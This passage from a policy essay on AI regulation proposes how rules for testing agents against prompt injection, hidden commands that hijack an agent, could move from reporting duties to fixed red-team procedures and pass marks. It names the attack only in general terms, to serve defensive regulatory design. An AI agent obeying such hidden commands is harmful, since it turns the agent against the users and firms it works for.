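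A government could reduce this problem by making flexibility depend on oversight. Every firm would start with exact minimum rules, such as a spending cap and an independent test, and could replace a rule with its own method only after the regulator had reviewed that method. If the regulator had too few staff, the minimum rules would stay in force and some better methods would have to wait. There may be no adequate minimum rules for an exceptionally dangerous model, in which case its release would also have to wait. Developers would reasonably complain about delays caused by the government's slow hiring, so the law could set fees for faster reviews and a deadline for each decision.

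### When testing should move from principle to rule

Toner and Fist recommend that developers first report the assessments they already run, which regulators can later turn into specific requirements. But regulators may never do so unless the law sets out what should trigger the change. For example, a government could set increasingly specific duties for testing whether hidden commands can hijack an agent.

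| Requirement | When to introduce it |
|---|---|
| Test the agent adequately before release, and report the methods and every result. | Now, because reporting does not require agreement on the best test. |
| Have an independent team send 500 new hidden commands to the agent, using test accounts but its real tools. | When different teams get similar results for the same agent. |
| Do not release the agent if more than a set share of the commands succeed. | When the results help predict hijackings in real use. |

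Suppose three teams test the same agent with 500 commands each. If 20, 24 and 27 commands succeed, the differences could be due to chance, and the procedure is probably consistent enough to require. If the numbers are 5, 24 and 90, the result depends mainly on who does the test, and a rule requiring it would encourage developers to hire the first team.

A test could give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Before setting a pass mark, the regulator could test ten agents and follow them for six months, counting successful and blocked hijackings per million emails. It would have to adjust for some agents facing more attacks than others. If the agents that did worst in the test also did worst in use, a pass mark would be worthwhile. If there was no relationship, it would reward developers for improving a score that had little to do with safety.

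The test also has to remain useful when models change. The regulator should try it on at least two generations of models and keep the attacks out of the law so that it can replace them within weeks. The exact rule would cover who runs the test, when, how many commands they send and what they report, but attackers and developers would not know which commands to expect.

Endless disagreement about methods might benefit developers by postponing the rule. The law could therefore give the regulator a year from the first reports to adopt a procedure or publish its reasons for waiting. A serious hijacking could justify an earlier, temporary rule, with a review date so that the regulator does not spend years guarding only against that kind of attack.

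A pass mark should also be easy to suspend. If nearly every agent passed while hijackings in real use kept rising, the regulator should stop accepting a pass as evidence of safety and go back to the broader duty until it had a better test. Developers would still have to test their agents and report all results, because officials would need them to work out what had gone wrong.
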